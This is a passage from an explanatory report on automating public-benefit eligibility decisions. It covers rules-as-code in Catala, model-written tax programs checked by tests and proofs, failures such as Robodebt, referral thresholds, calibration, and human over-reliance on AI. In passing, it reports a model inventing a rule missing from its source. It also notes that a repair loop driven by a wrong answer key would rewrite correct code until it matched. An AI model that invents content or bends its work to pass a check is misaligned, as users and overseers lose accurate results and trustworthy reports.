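If officials can't keep up with the exceptions, the agency could let the model approve claims but not refuse them. When the model finds that the lodger counts and the family therefore qualifies, the engine makes the award. Otherwise an official decides. The argument for this is that a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful award, which costs the agency some money. A refusal can leave a family short of food, and many families won't appeal.

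The agency has to define "favour" by the outcome of the application, not by the value of a single field. Suppose the mother earns 450 dollars a week, or 1,950 a month, and the lodger earns 1,000 a month. Without him, she and her son are under the limit of 2,150 dollars for two people. If he counts as part of the household, its income is 2,950 dollars against a limit of 2,700 for three, and the application is refused.

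Models may also decide in the applicant's favour less often than a sympathetic official would. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco found that models' answers leaned towards governments and companies. When asked how long it is reasonable to detain an immigrant before removal, people gave a median answer of 10 days and models gave 90. For the length of a ban on working for a competitor, the median was 6 months for people and 12 for models. The models had no case facts and were told not to explain their reasoning, so their answers might lean less in a real case. An agency could check this by testing its model on past cases that officials decided in the applicant's favour.

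The main objection to letting the model grant claims but not refuse them is that nobody appeals against an award. If the model is too generous in how it counts lodgers, its mistakes will accumulate unnoticed, and applicants will learn which phrases get a claim approved. The agency would have to audit a sample of awards and promise not to reclaim money from families who told the truth, since otherwise an error in their favour would leave them in debt. Officials may also come to assume that the model has already rejected every case it passes to them. The agency could make that assumption less reliable by including some unmarked cases that the model would have granted.

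The approach doesn't carry over to disputes between private parties, because if a model gives the director the benefit of the doubt about the company car, the creditors bear the loss.

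## Who writes the engine's rules, and how is their correctness shown?

After the agency decides which lodgers count as part of a household, someone still has to turn that decision, and all the other rules of the food allowance, into code. Until recently only people could do this formalisation. Language models can now do much of it, but the agency still has to check the result.

### Lawyers and programmers in pairs

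*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes how French agencies usually build this kind of software. Lawyers read the statute and write a specification in plain language. Programmers then write code from the specification, often without reading the statute. When the specification is ambiguous, the programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers. Finally, the lawyers write as many test cases as the budget allows.

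Catala, the language Boven and colleagues used for Dutch insolvency law, is meant to let lawyers and programmers work together. A Catala file contains the text of the law, with the code for each paragraph directly after it. The programmer writes the code, and the lawyer checks that it matches the paragraph's meaning.

Catala also follows the way statutes are written, with a general rule first and exceptions later. Section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their home keep up to 250,000 dollars of the gain tax-free, if they owned it and lived in it for two of the last five years. A later paragraph raises the limit to 500,000 dollars for some married couples. Another withdraws the exemption from anyone who used it in the previous two years, and another gives some widows and widowers the higher limit. In most programming languages, a programmer would have to merge these rules into one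 nested condition that no longer looks like the law. In Catala, each exception stays under its own paragraph, and the software combines them. If two exceptions apply at once and nobody has ranked them, the program stops with an error instead of picking one.

Formalising statutes is slow. Four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers covered about 15% of Section 121 of the US tax code, although that part contains the section's hardest exceptions. Merigoux and colleagues think a small team could formalise the whole tax code in a few years. The work can also expose errors in existing software. When they wrote France's family benefit rules in Catala and compared the result with the code behind the government's online simulator, they found that the simulator applied an income cap to one-child families in overseas territories, whom the law exempts.

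A lawyer reviewing the code can still miss errors. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 French law students the code for the start of Section 121, in which they had replaced a "less than or equal to" sign with "greater than or equal to". After a short question session, seven were willing to certify that the code did exactly what the law said, but only two of the seven spotted the error. The researchers found this encouraging, since none of the students had programmed before and few could have known US tax law. But the other five would have certified code with a reversed comparison, so an agency shouldn't rely on a lawyer's signature without tests.

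Even with a good language, a national tax engine is a large undertaking. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* describes how France calculates income tax with an in-house language designed in 1990, which fewer and fewer people know how to maintain. The IRS started afresh with Direct File, a free online filing service that it piloted in 12 states in 2024 and closed after the 2025 season. Its developers wrote the rules by hand as a network of facts, in which a formula calculates each derived fact, such as taxable income, from other facts. Sarah Lawsky, a law professor, discusses the project as legal formalisation in *Direct File as Formalization* (2026). Although Direct File handled only fairly simple returns, Han and colleagues, citing a March 2026 audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, say it cost 16 million dollars and took more than two years to build.

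### What models could do in early 2025

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (March 2025) reports four experiments at Georgetown University on whether models could take over some of this work. The experiments used seven states' rules for SNAP and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The models, mainly GPT-4o, are now well out of date, but the ways they failed are still useful to know.

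The researchers began by asking chatbots who was eligible. Graders scored the answers a little over 4 out of 5 for being current and specific to the state, but only about 3 for completeness. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the states' policy manuals, its summaries were mostly accurate but still incomplete, averaging 1.7 out of 5 for completeness on SNAP in Georgia. Asked for the eligibility criteria there, the model listed conditions such as being aged 53 to 59 and volunteering for a work programme, so an engine built on that summary would refuse almost everyone.

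In the third experiment, the model filled in a template with a slot for each value, such as the income limit for a given family size. Working from memory, GPT-4o got none of the income or asset limits right in any of the three states tested. With passages from the manuals, it got all but one category of rule fully right in each state. In Georgia, the passages lacked the relevant rule, and the model made up an answer instead of leaving the slot empty.

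Finally, the researchers asked for a working program to decide who must register for work under SNAP in Georgia. A short prompt produced a program that crashed because it relied on a "school status" that it never collected. A long, detailed prompt did best, though the result was only partly correct. In a third approach, from which the researchers had expected more, the model summarised the policy, turned the summary into an outline of the logic, and turned the outline into code. Each step added errors to those of the last, and the final program didn't run. The outline, for example, exempted every carer from registering, when the policy exempts only those who look after a young child or someone incapacitated.

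The Digital Government Hub researchers also had no expert-written test cases, so they judged the code by reading it. They had no way to catch the mistake about carers before the model built on it.

### One function for each line of the form

Han and colleagues also divided the task into small steps, but they had a way to check each one. They formalised US tax forms and the IRS's instructions for them instead of the statute. A form already consists of numbered boxes, or cells, and the instructions explain how to fill in each one. The work goes through five stages:

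1. Software lists every cell on the form.
2. Each calculated cell gets an empty function, which is a small piece of program with named inputs and one output.
3. A model reads the instructions and fills in the functions.
4. The program runs on example returns for which the right value of every cell is known.
5. If a cell comes out wrong, the model rewrites that cell's function and the program runs again, for up to 20 rounds.

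One of these cells holds the cap on how much state and local tax people can deduct from their 2025 income. For most taxpayers the cap is 40,000 dollars. It falls by 30 cents for each dollar of income above 500,000, but never below 10,000. Someone with an income of 550,000 has a cap of 40,000 − 0.3 × 50,000 = 25,000 dollars. If the program gives 40,000 instead, the system can identify the function to rewrite. If only the final tax bill were available, the error might be in any of hundreds of cells.

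The example returns came from OpenTaxSolver, free tax software written by volunteers. After the repairs, the researchers froze the program and tested it on the TaxCalcBench returns, which the model had not seen. The full program covers 26 federal and state forms in more than 10,000 lines of Lean, a language that also lets a computer check proofs.

The paper gives its results as percentages and refers to 51 test returns throughout, but only the 2024 scores fit that number. For the 2025 tax year, the scores of models that answered directly are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 returns, and the programs' scores are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40. The table uses 40 to convert the programs' 2025 scores into returns. "Self-debugging" is the ordinary method, in which the model sees how the program went wrong and revises it as a whole.

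| Model | Correct on first attempt (of 40) | After self-debugging | After cell-by-cell repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Kimi K3 | 25 | 38 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22 | 37 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 38 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium reasoning) | 7 | 15 | 38 |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When GPT-6 filled in the returns directly, it got 38% right without help and 66% with web search, or about 19 and 33 of 50. Its first program got 38 of 40 right. The ten missing returns can't explain all of that difference, because even if GPT-6 with web search had failed all ten, it would have got only 33 of the other 40 right. Claude Opus 5.5 got 64% right with web search but only 52.5% with its first program, so for that model writing a program worked better than filling in the returns directly only after the program was repaired.

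Cell-by-cell repair greatly improved GPT-5.5's results, but three other models did better with self-debugging. The results for 2024 make it harder to choose between the methods. GPT-6's first program got all 51 returns right. Cell-by-cell repair kept that score, but self-debugging lowered it to 44. GPT-5.5 got 37 returns right with self-debugging but only 18 with cell-by-cell repair, mostly because a mistake in the line that calculates the refund made every return with a refund wrong. An agency would do better to try both methods and keep the program that passes more tests.

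It also needs to know what the tests leave out. A branch is one of the alternative routes through a piece of code, such as the reduced cap for people who earn more than 500,000 dollars. The repair examples, at most two for each form, reached about 93% of the cells in the 2025 program but only 44% of the branches. If both examples have ordinary incomes, the cap comes out at 40,000 dollars and the cell passes, even if the model omitted the reduction. The test returns reached 73% of the branches, so more than a quarter were untested despite GPT-6's perfect score, and these tend to apply to people in unusual circumstances.

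### What a proof adds

Unlike a test, which checks one set of inputs, a proof can cover all of them. Han and colleagues picked 50 cells at random and compared Claude Opus 5.5's function for each with a reference version. An AI coding agent tried either to prove in Lean that the two would always give the same answer or to find inputs on which they differed.

It proved 43 of the 50 pairs equivalent and found a counterexample for each of the other seven. The researchers examined these seven by hand and found that six were Opus's mistakes. In a Virginia form that gives an extra exemption to people over 65, the program looked for the spouse's date of birth under the label "SpouseDOB", but the label in the input file ended with a colon. The program therefore never found the date or gave the exemption for an older spouse. A test would catch this only if its examples included a spouse over 65.

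In the seventh pair, the reference was wrong. It gave certain widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the instructions. A test that used this reference as its answer key would have failed the model's correct function, and a repair loop would have changed the function until it was wrong too.

A proof of this kind shows only that two versions agree. If the model and the author of the reference had both misread an instruction in the same way, the proof would still have succeeded. Such a proof is most useful when the versions are written independently. An agency could have a lawyer and programmer write the food allowance in Catala, have a model write it separately, and use software to search for households for which the two versions give different results. The lawyer would then settle a handful of concrete cases instead of reading thousands of lines of code.

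### Testing without an answer key

Most agencies have no set of cases with answers known to be right. Old decisions contain mistakes, and working out new answers by hand takes an expert's time. Answers from other software can't always be trusted either. According to Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, OpenTaxSolver once misapplied the eligibility rules for a tax credit for low-paid workers.

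Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by comparing cases with one another. A tester may not know how much tax a blind person owes, but US law gives blind people a larger deduction, so a blind taxpayer should never owe more than a sighted one whose return is otherwise identical. If the program calculates a higher tax for the blind taxpayer, it has a bug. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) applied this method to an open-source US tax program and linked it to the legal principle that courts should follow their earlier decisions in similar cases. For the food allowance, one such test would check that a rise in income never turns a refusal into an award.

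Simple comparisons between outputs can miss large errors. Suppose a single person pays 10% on the first 11,600 dollars of income and 12% on the next part. On 20,000 dollars, the tax is 1,160 + 1,008 = 2,168 dollars. A faulty program that charges 12% on everything would give 2,400 dollars. It would still pass a test that checks whether tax rises with income, since it would charge 3,600 dollars on 30,000.

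Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues therefore compare three cases at a time and look at how fast the tax rises. The table shows their method applied to incomes of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 dollars.

| | Correct program | Faulty program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax on 5,000 dollars | 500 | 600 |
| Tax on 10,000 dollars | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Tax on 20,000 dollars | 2,168 | 2,400 |
| Average rise per extra dollar, 5,000 to 10,000 | 10 cents | 12 cents |
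| Average rise per extra dollar, 5,000 to 20,000 | 11.1 cents | 12 cents |

Because the higher rate starts at 11,600, the average rise should be steeper over the wider range. In the faulty program it stays the same, so the program fails the test. But a program with rates of 11% and 13% would pass, because the test checks only the pattern, not the amounts. Someone still has to compare the rates with the law.

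The researchers used these comparisons to improve tax programs written by models from 2024. One model read the law, others wrote the code, and another wrote the tests and sent any failures back for repair. In the hardest task, on pension withdrawals, GPT-4o-mini wrote ten programs, and the worst passed 45% of the final checks. Simple comparisons during development raised that to 55%, and three-way comparisons raised it to 69%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the worst program went from 78% to 86% and then 93%. The three-way comparisons roughly quadrupled the amount of text the models had to process, but that is little extra computing for rules that an agency will use for a year. A model that misunderstands the law may also invent the wrong comparison, so a lawyer should read the list. This is much quicker than reading the code because the comparisons can be stated in ordinary sentences, such as "a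 blind taxpayer never owes more".

### A test for every route through the rules

Testers who know what to look for when comparing results still need to choose which cases to try. In concolic testing, software chooses the cases by working through the program's branches. It runs the program on actual numbers (the "concrete" part of the name) while tracking the conditions those numbers met (the "symbolic" part). *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) presents a tool that does this for Catala and explains it with an invented income tax. The normal rate is 20%. Households with an income of 10,000 dollars or less pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%.

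The tool starts with an income of zero and no children. The 10% rate applies, and the tool notes the two conditions that led there: income is no more than 10,000, and there are fewer than three children. It then reverses one condition at a time and asks a solver for numbers that fit. This leads to four cases:

| Income (dollars) | Children | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10% rate, no tax |
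| 0 | 3 | Error: two exceptions apply |
| 10,000.01 | 2 | 20% rate, 2,000 dollars |
| 10,000.01 | 3 | 15% rate, 1,500 dollars |

These cover every route through the rules. In the second case, the law itself leaves unclear what a poor family with three children should pay. With an income of $10,000, the family could owe $1,000 or $1,500. A programmer working alone might choose one amount without noticing, by checking one condition before the other.

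Goutagny and colleagues ran the tool on the French housing benefit rules, which take up 19,655 lines of Catala, including the text of the law. It generated 186,390 test cases in under seven hours and found one conflict. The conflict arises when a tenant shares a single bedroom with flatmates, because the law has one rule for flat-shares and another for rented rooms. One of Catala's creators had already found it by hand. The public bodies he asked thought the case unlikely to arise and gave no ruling, so the program still has no answer for it.

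The researchers also planted errors in 20 copies of the program, for example by deleting or duplicating an exception. The tool found all 20, in an average of about half a second each. All of these errors make a program stop or contradict itself. If someone had mistyped an income limit, the program would run normally, and the tool would report an ordinary result that a person would have to recognise as wrong. Nobody can check 186,390 results by hand, but the tool makes checking easier by choosing round amounts where it can. An agency could also run metamorphic comparisons on the generated cases and have lawyers check a sample.

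### When the code is right and the rule is wrong

Many failures of government software are bugs. The Canadian government's Phoenix payroll system, which Goutagny and colleagues cite, was supposed to save 70 million dollars a year. Instead, it caused pay problems for more than half of the government's civil servants and led to 2.2 billion dollars in unplanned spending. In France, the army's Louvois system underpaid some military families and overpaid others, who were asked to return the money years later. Better testing can prevent these bugs, but it can't help much if the program does exactly what the agency wanted and that was unlawful.

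Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and looked for people who had been overpaid welfare, is the best-known example. The software divided a person's yearly pay from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher and the person couldn't show what they had really earned, the government claimed a debt. But the law based each payment on what the person actually earned in that fortnight.

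The same thing could happen with the food allowance. A mother of two has no income from January to June and receives the allowance. In July she finds a job that pays 5,600 dollars a month, and she stops claiming. Over the year she earns 33,600 dollars, an average of 2,800 a month, which is over the limit of 2,700 for a household of three. An engine that used the average would decide that she was never eligible and demand six months of the allowance back, and its trace would show no error.

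In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement of a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million dollars from about 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging did not fit the legislation.

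Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. Between 2013 and 2015, a system called MiDAS looked for fraud largely without human review. According to the claimants' case, as described by a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the system spread the pay an employer reported for a quarter across every week of that quarter. People who had worked for only part of the quarter, and had truthfully reported no income for the rest, could appear to have lied. If they didn't answer the system's questionnaire in time, it recorded a finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the amount they had received. A state review of more than 22,000 of these findings concluded that 93% did not involve fraud.

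In both cases, averaging was in the agency's specification, so a proof that the code matched the specification would have succeeded, and tests based on the specification would have passed. A metamorphic test based on the statute would have exposed the error. For example, if two mothers have the same income from January to June and one of them finds work in July, the law gives them the same allowance for those six months, but an engine that averages over the year treats them differently. Catala's layout could also have helped, because the averaging code would have had to appear directly under a provision about income in each fortnight.

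Models don't remove this risk. Han and colleagues' programs follow the IRS's instructions, which have less legal authority than the statute, so a mistake in the instructions would end up in the program. A model that formalises a benefits manual would also copy an unlawful averaging rule. The guide to Catala warns that automating the law is never neutral, and advises caution about using it beyond tax and social benefits. Yet Robodebt was a social benefits system, and the people running it had legal advice that averaging was a problem. An agency can require every rule in the engine to cite the provision it applies, but it also has to give someone the power to reject a rule that the provision doesn't support.

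## When should a case go to a person instead?

Even when the engine's rules are right, the system can't always determine whether a family qualifies. A payslip may be blurred, or a lodger may be a borderline case. The system can refer these applications to an official, but each referral costs money and keeps a family waiting. The agency therefore needs a rule for deciding which cases are doubtful enough to refer.

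### The referral rule

The standard answer comes from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), a paper on pattern-recognition machines. Applied to a benefits agency, its rule is that the system should refer a case to a person when the chance of an error multiplied by its cost is greater than the cost of review.

Suppose a wrong refusal of the food allowance costs $2,000, including the harm to the family, while a wrong award costs $400 and a review by an official costs $40. For now, assume that officials are always right.

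| What the system would do | Cost if wrong (dollars) | Refer if the chance of error is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | 2,000 | 40 ÷ 2,000 = 2% |
| Award | 400 | 40 ÷ 400 = 10% |

If the chance of error is 5%, a refusal has an expected cost of $100 and an award has an expected cost of $20, so an official should look at the refusal, but the system should go ahead with the award.

The system should award the allowance if the family has more than a 90% chance of qualifying, refuse it if the chance is below 2%, and refer everything in between to an official. If the agency had no officials, the system should award the allowance to any family with more than a one in six chance of qualifying, because at one in six, awarding and refusing have the same expected cost of 333 dollars.

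The 2,000 dollars is a value judgement, and an agency may not want to put a price on a family going hungry. It could instead set a maximum error rate for automatic decisions and automate as many as possible, an approach Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) describe in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. They prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule, a cut-off on expected loss. Setting an error rate therefore still puts a price on a wrong refusal, but leaves it unstated. Jurayj and colleagues stated their price, charging 270 dollars for each unanswered tax case.

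In this rule, the chance of error means the chance that the *decision* is wrong, so an illegible digit that can't change the outcome is no reason to refer a case to a person.

### Can the system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

The rule needs calibrated confidence scores, meaning that about 98% of the decisions scored at 98% are correct. To test this, the agency takes cases with known answers, groups them by confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct decisions. A reliability diagram charts this comparison. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size.

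Suppose 800 cases have an average confidence of 99% but only 97% are right, and another 200 have an average confidence of 80% but only 70% are right. The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 percentage points. The 2-point gap in the larger group triples the chance of error there, from 1% to 3%. A refusal in that group therefore has an expected cost of 60 dollars instead of 20, and should have gone to an official.

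Checking a threshold as low as 2% also takes many cases. Even if every refusal in the test is correct, the agency needs to test 149 refusals to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%.

A score can separate right answers from wrong ones and still be badly calibrated. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, combined 40 signals, such as image quality and whether two different readings agreed, to score values that GPT-4o extracted from invoices. A correct value got a higher score than an incorrect one about 93% of the time, but the expected calibration error was 19.9 points. A correction fitted on separate data cut the error to 3.4 points and hardly changed the ranking. The test covered only 267 fields.

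Asking the model how sure it is works much less well. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank OCBC, asked two models to extract fields from business documents and state their confidence in each value. It then built a combined score that took into account whether the text was legible, whether the value was where similar forms put it, whether it passed format and arithmetic checks, and whether the other model agreed. The table shows the percentage of fields each method could accept without review while keeping the error rate among those fields within a limit.

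| Documents | Stated confidence, 10% limit | Combined score, 10% limit | Combined score, 5% limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real invoices | 0.1–1.6 | 49.4 | 28.1 |
| Synthetic invoices | 0.1–7.0 | 72.3 | 68.4 |
| Advertising orders | 0.1–2.9 | 70.8 | 41.3 |

Asking the same model five times and counting how often its answers matched worked no better than using its stated confidence, because it often repeated the same mistake. The study reports no results for a limit as strict as the 2% that refusals would need. The combined score also depends heavily on having seen similar layouts before. Referring unfamiliar payslips to a person makes sense, but people who work for small or unusual employers will then wait longer for their money.

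### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods turn a confidence score into a formal guarantee, even if the score is poor. To get a 90% guarantee from 99 past cases with known answers, the agency would follow three steps:

1. For each past case, subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct answer from 1.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
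3. In each new case, keep every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30.

If the model gives "qualifies" a probability of 0.90, only that answer remains, and the system can decide. If it gives "qualifies" 0.60 and "does not qualify" 0.40, both remain, and the case goes to an official. On average, the answers that remain will include the right one in at least 90% of cases.

Even with this guarantee, more than 10% of the automatic decisions could be wrong. Suppose both answers remain in 600 of 1,000 cases. None of those cases counts as an error, because one of the two answers must be right, so all 100 permitted errors could fall among the 400 cases decided automatically, an error rate of 25%. An agency should use a related method that limits the error rate among automatic decisions, as Jin and colleagues did, and apply it separately to refusals and awards.

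All of these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same mix as the old ones, and they can fail badly when that isn't true. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) tested five models trained to recognise kidney disease from the records of a hospital in India, where 62.5% of the patients in the data had the disease. With a 90% target, the conformal method included the right answer for 80–98% of patients there, depending on the model. Among 97 patients in Boston, of whom 23.7% had the disease, it included the right answer for only 21–25%. This was an extreme test, because the Boston records lacked seven of the 24 measurements and the researcher filled the gaps with typical Indian values. But a benefits agency could face a milder version whenever a factory closes and hundreds of people apply with redundancy payments of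 a kind that was rare in earlier cases.

The guarantee can also fail when the system changes, even if the applicants stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) explains that changing a model's settings after calibration removes the basis for the guarantee, although the true coverage may rise, fall or barely move. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage fell from 90% to 74% when a model was shown other models unanimously giving a wrong answer. An agency should recalibrate after every update and should not show the model another model's opinion.

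Even without any change, the guarantee is weaker because errors tend to cluster in the same document, so twenty fields from one receipt provide less evidence than twenty from different receipts. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) measured this clustering in 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts and found that it roughly halved the effective sample size.

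Gurram tested the common shortcut of building the confidence score and choosing the threshold on the same data. With a 10% target, the error rate averaged 12.7% and exceeded the target in 95% of random splits of the data. Using separate data lowered the average to 9.6%, with the system accepting 31.8% of fields, but almost half of the splits still exceeded 10%. Only one guarantee had assumptions that suited whole documents, and under it the system accepted 6% of fields. The true error rates may be lower than these figures because the automatic answer key was too strict. When people checked the fields accepted by the method that averaged 9.6%, they found 1.3% wrong.

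*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends setting the threshold on one set of cases, testing it once on another, and reporting the share of cases sent to review along with the serious errors that remain. An agency should also have officials check a random sample of automatic decisions every month, since calculations made before launch can't detect later changes in the mix of cases.

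### Approve alone, never refuse alone

Many agencies could avoid the 2% threshold by letting the system approve applications but never refuse them. This extends the earlier idea about open-textured terms to whole decisions.

Refusals should go to a person more readily than approvals because, as argued earlier, wrongful refusals do more harm and often go unappealed. Refusals also need a much lower error rate, which is harder to prove and harder to maintain when the mix of cases changes. Some laws already require a clinician to make any denial of medical cover, or give people a right to human review.

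The policy wastes some effort. For example, a family of three with an income of 6,000 dollars a month is far over the limit of 2,700. If the chance of error is 0.1%, an automatic refusal has an expected cost of 2 dollars, while checking it would cost the agency 40. Officials could check such cases quickly, but they will stop looking carefully if nearly every refusal in their queue is right.

A system with approve-only authority makes the same wrong awards as one that makes every decision, but officials correct some of the wrong refusals. Suppose the system approves 7,000 of 10,000 applications and 3% of those awards are wrong. The 210 wrong awards would cost 84,000 dollars, while having officials review all 7,000 would cost 280,000. Improper payments would be higher than in an all-human process only if the system made more wrong awards than officials would. An audit would show whether it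 does, and checking 5% of the awards would cost 14,000 dollars. The agency should also expect pressure to loosen the approval threshold, because such a system can save more staff time only by approving more cases.

The strongest objection is that a system can turn people away without refusing them, by leaving an application pending or asking for more payslips until the applicant gives up. If 15% of eligible families never answer such a request, and each family that drops out represents a cost of 2,000 dollars, then each request to an eligible family has an expected cost of 0.15 × 2,000 = 300 dollars. Even if only 2% dropped out, the expected cost would be 40 dollars, the same as having an official review the file.

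Delay also changes the thresholds. If waiting for a review costs an eligible family 100 dollars, the system should award the allowance unless the chance of error is above 28%, instead of 10%. The threshold for refusals hardly changes, because few of the people the system would refuse are eligible. So when the queue gets longer, the agency should approve more of the doubtful cases without review.

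Approve-only authority therefore needs some rules for when the applicant or the agency fails to respond. The agency should search payroll records before asking the applicant for anything, and treat an abandoned application as a refusal that an official must sign. If the agency misses its deadline, it could start paying provisionally.

### Medicaid's work requirement

American states will soon face these choices on a large scale. From January 2027, most adults whom the Affordable Care Act made eligible for Medicaid must either show that they are exempt or spend 80 hours a month on work, study, community service or other qualifying activities. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026) reports that states must also check eligibility at least twice a year. Six state agencies have committed to using AI tools for this, and 21 more are considering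 it.

According to the article, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, and Himaja Nagireddy, a doctoral student, would let AI handle objective checks, such as looking up a county's unemployment rate. They would also let it extract facts from payslips or doctors' notes, with uncertain cases going to staff. They argue that AI, used well, could approve large numbers of people. But they consider it riskier to let AI judge "medical frailty", which depends on whether a condition "significantly impairs" someone's ability to work or volunteer.

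Payroll records showing 96 hours of work are enough to approve an enrollee, but records showing 74 hours are not enough to disenrol one, because the person may have a second job, a college course or an exemption. epocrates' *One in five employed Medicaid enrollees at risk* (2026), a summary of a study in JAMA Health Forum, warns that even people with jobs may lose coverage if their hours fluctuate or they don't meet the reporting rules. Automatic approval therefore suits this programme well, but automatic disenrolment would treat missing records as proof that a person had not worked enough hours.

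The paperwork objection applies here too. Families USA (2026), an advocacy group, cites an estimate by the advisory firm Manatt that the federal government's interim rule will cause at least 1.8 million more people to lose coverage each year than a plain reading of the statute would. The group blames unrealistic paperwork burdens.

Mello and Nagireddy also point out that states must choose between minimising wrongful disenrolment and minimising the risk of federal enforcement for keeping ineligible people enrolled. Under the referral rule, if the threat of penalties raised the cost of a wrong approval from 400 to 2,000 dollars, the threshold for automatic approval would fall from 10% to 2%, and many more eligible people would have to wait for an official. A state that couldn't hire enough officials would have a backlog.

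### What does review achieve?

The calculations so far assume that officials always get the answer right, but they don't. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites a federal statistic that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect, although this figure appears to include procedural faults as well as wrong outcomes.

Reviewers also tend to accept a machine's mistakes. Among the Los Angeles caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study, a chatbot's perceived accuracy was almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They took about as long per question with the chatbot's suggestions (37 seconds) as without (38). In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers to clear-cut questions, but also 58.7% of its incorrect ones.

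People are more likely to accept a model's wrong answer when it comes with evidence that appears to support it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them a model's answer with citations and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 cases where at least one did.

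These numbers are small, but they bear on the earlier suggestion to collect the official's answer before showing her the model's. The physicians had already answered on their own, and many still abandoned correct answers. If an official and the model disagree, the agency should send the case to a second official who hasn't seen the model's answer.

Not everyone defers this much. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that over-reliance was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. In Grimon and Mills's field trial of 4,681 cases, reported in *Better Together?* (2025), some child protection workers could see an algorithm's risk predictions when choosing which reports to investigate. They didn't follow the predictions mechanically, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. However, using a risk score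 as one input to a decision is different from approving a finished draft.

### The Colorado trial

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford built a tool for unemployment claims with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's Department of Labor and Employment, and tested its drafts with real adjudicators. When a worker quits, the right to benefits depends on why, and the worker and employer often disagree. An adjudicator then sends them follow-up questions. In the tool, one model suggested topics for these questions and another drafted them. Both were small Llama 3 models that the team had trained on past claims and could run inside the state's systems.

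Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims from people who had quit, using the tool in alternate weeks. Each claim was assigned to four of them, two with the tool and two without, which produced 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers and senior managers then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Average drafting time | 4 seconds less with the tool (p = 0.8) |
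| Reviewers' preference | No clear difference between drafts with and without the tool (p = 0.37) |
| Questions per follow-up | 4.3 with the tool, 3.8 without (p = 0.002) |
| Claims with a follow-up | 87% with and without the tool |
| Model drafts sent without edits | 22% |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, so only the rise in the number of questions is clear. The tool didn't lead adjudicators to contact more people, but it gave the people they contacted slightly more questions to answer.

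All eight adjudicators nevertheless called the tool useful, and half thought it saved time. A comparison with old files would also have made it look better than it was. In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. But they preferred the adjudicators' unaided drafts from the trial to the originals by a wider margin, 56% to 26%. The adjudicators may have been unusually good, or taken more care because they were in a study and had no backlog.

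The researchers found no sign of over-reliance. Adjudicators edited most drafts, and reviewers preferred the edited versions to the model's own. This is better evidence for human review than the caseworker study offers, but the trial included no planted errors, so it can't show how many errors an adjudicator would miss. It also measured the quality of questions, not whether anyone correctly received or lost benefits. Newer models might write better drafts, but adjudicators would still need time to read and edit them.

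### Putting imperfect review into the rule

If officials catch only half of the system's mistakes, a review prevents half as much harm for the same 40 dollars, and the thresholds double to 4% for refusals and 20% for awards. Taken literally, the rule would let the system issue more refusals without review because officials are bad at checking them. The agency should improve the review before accepting that result.

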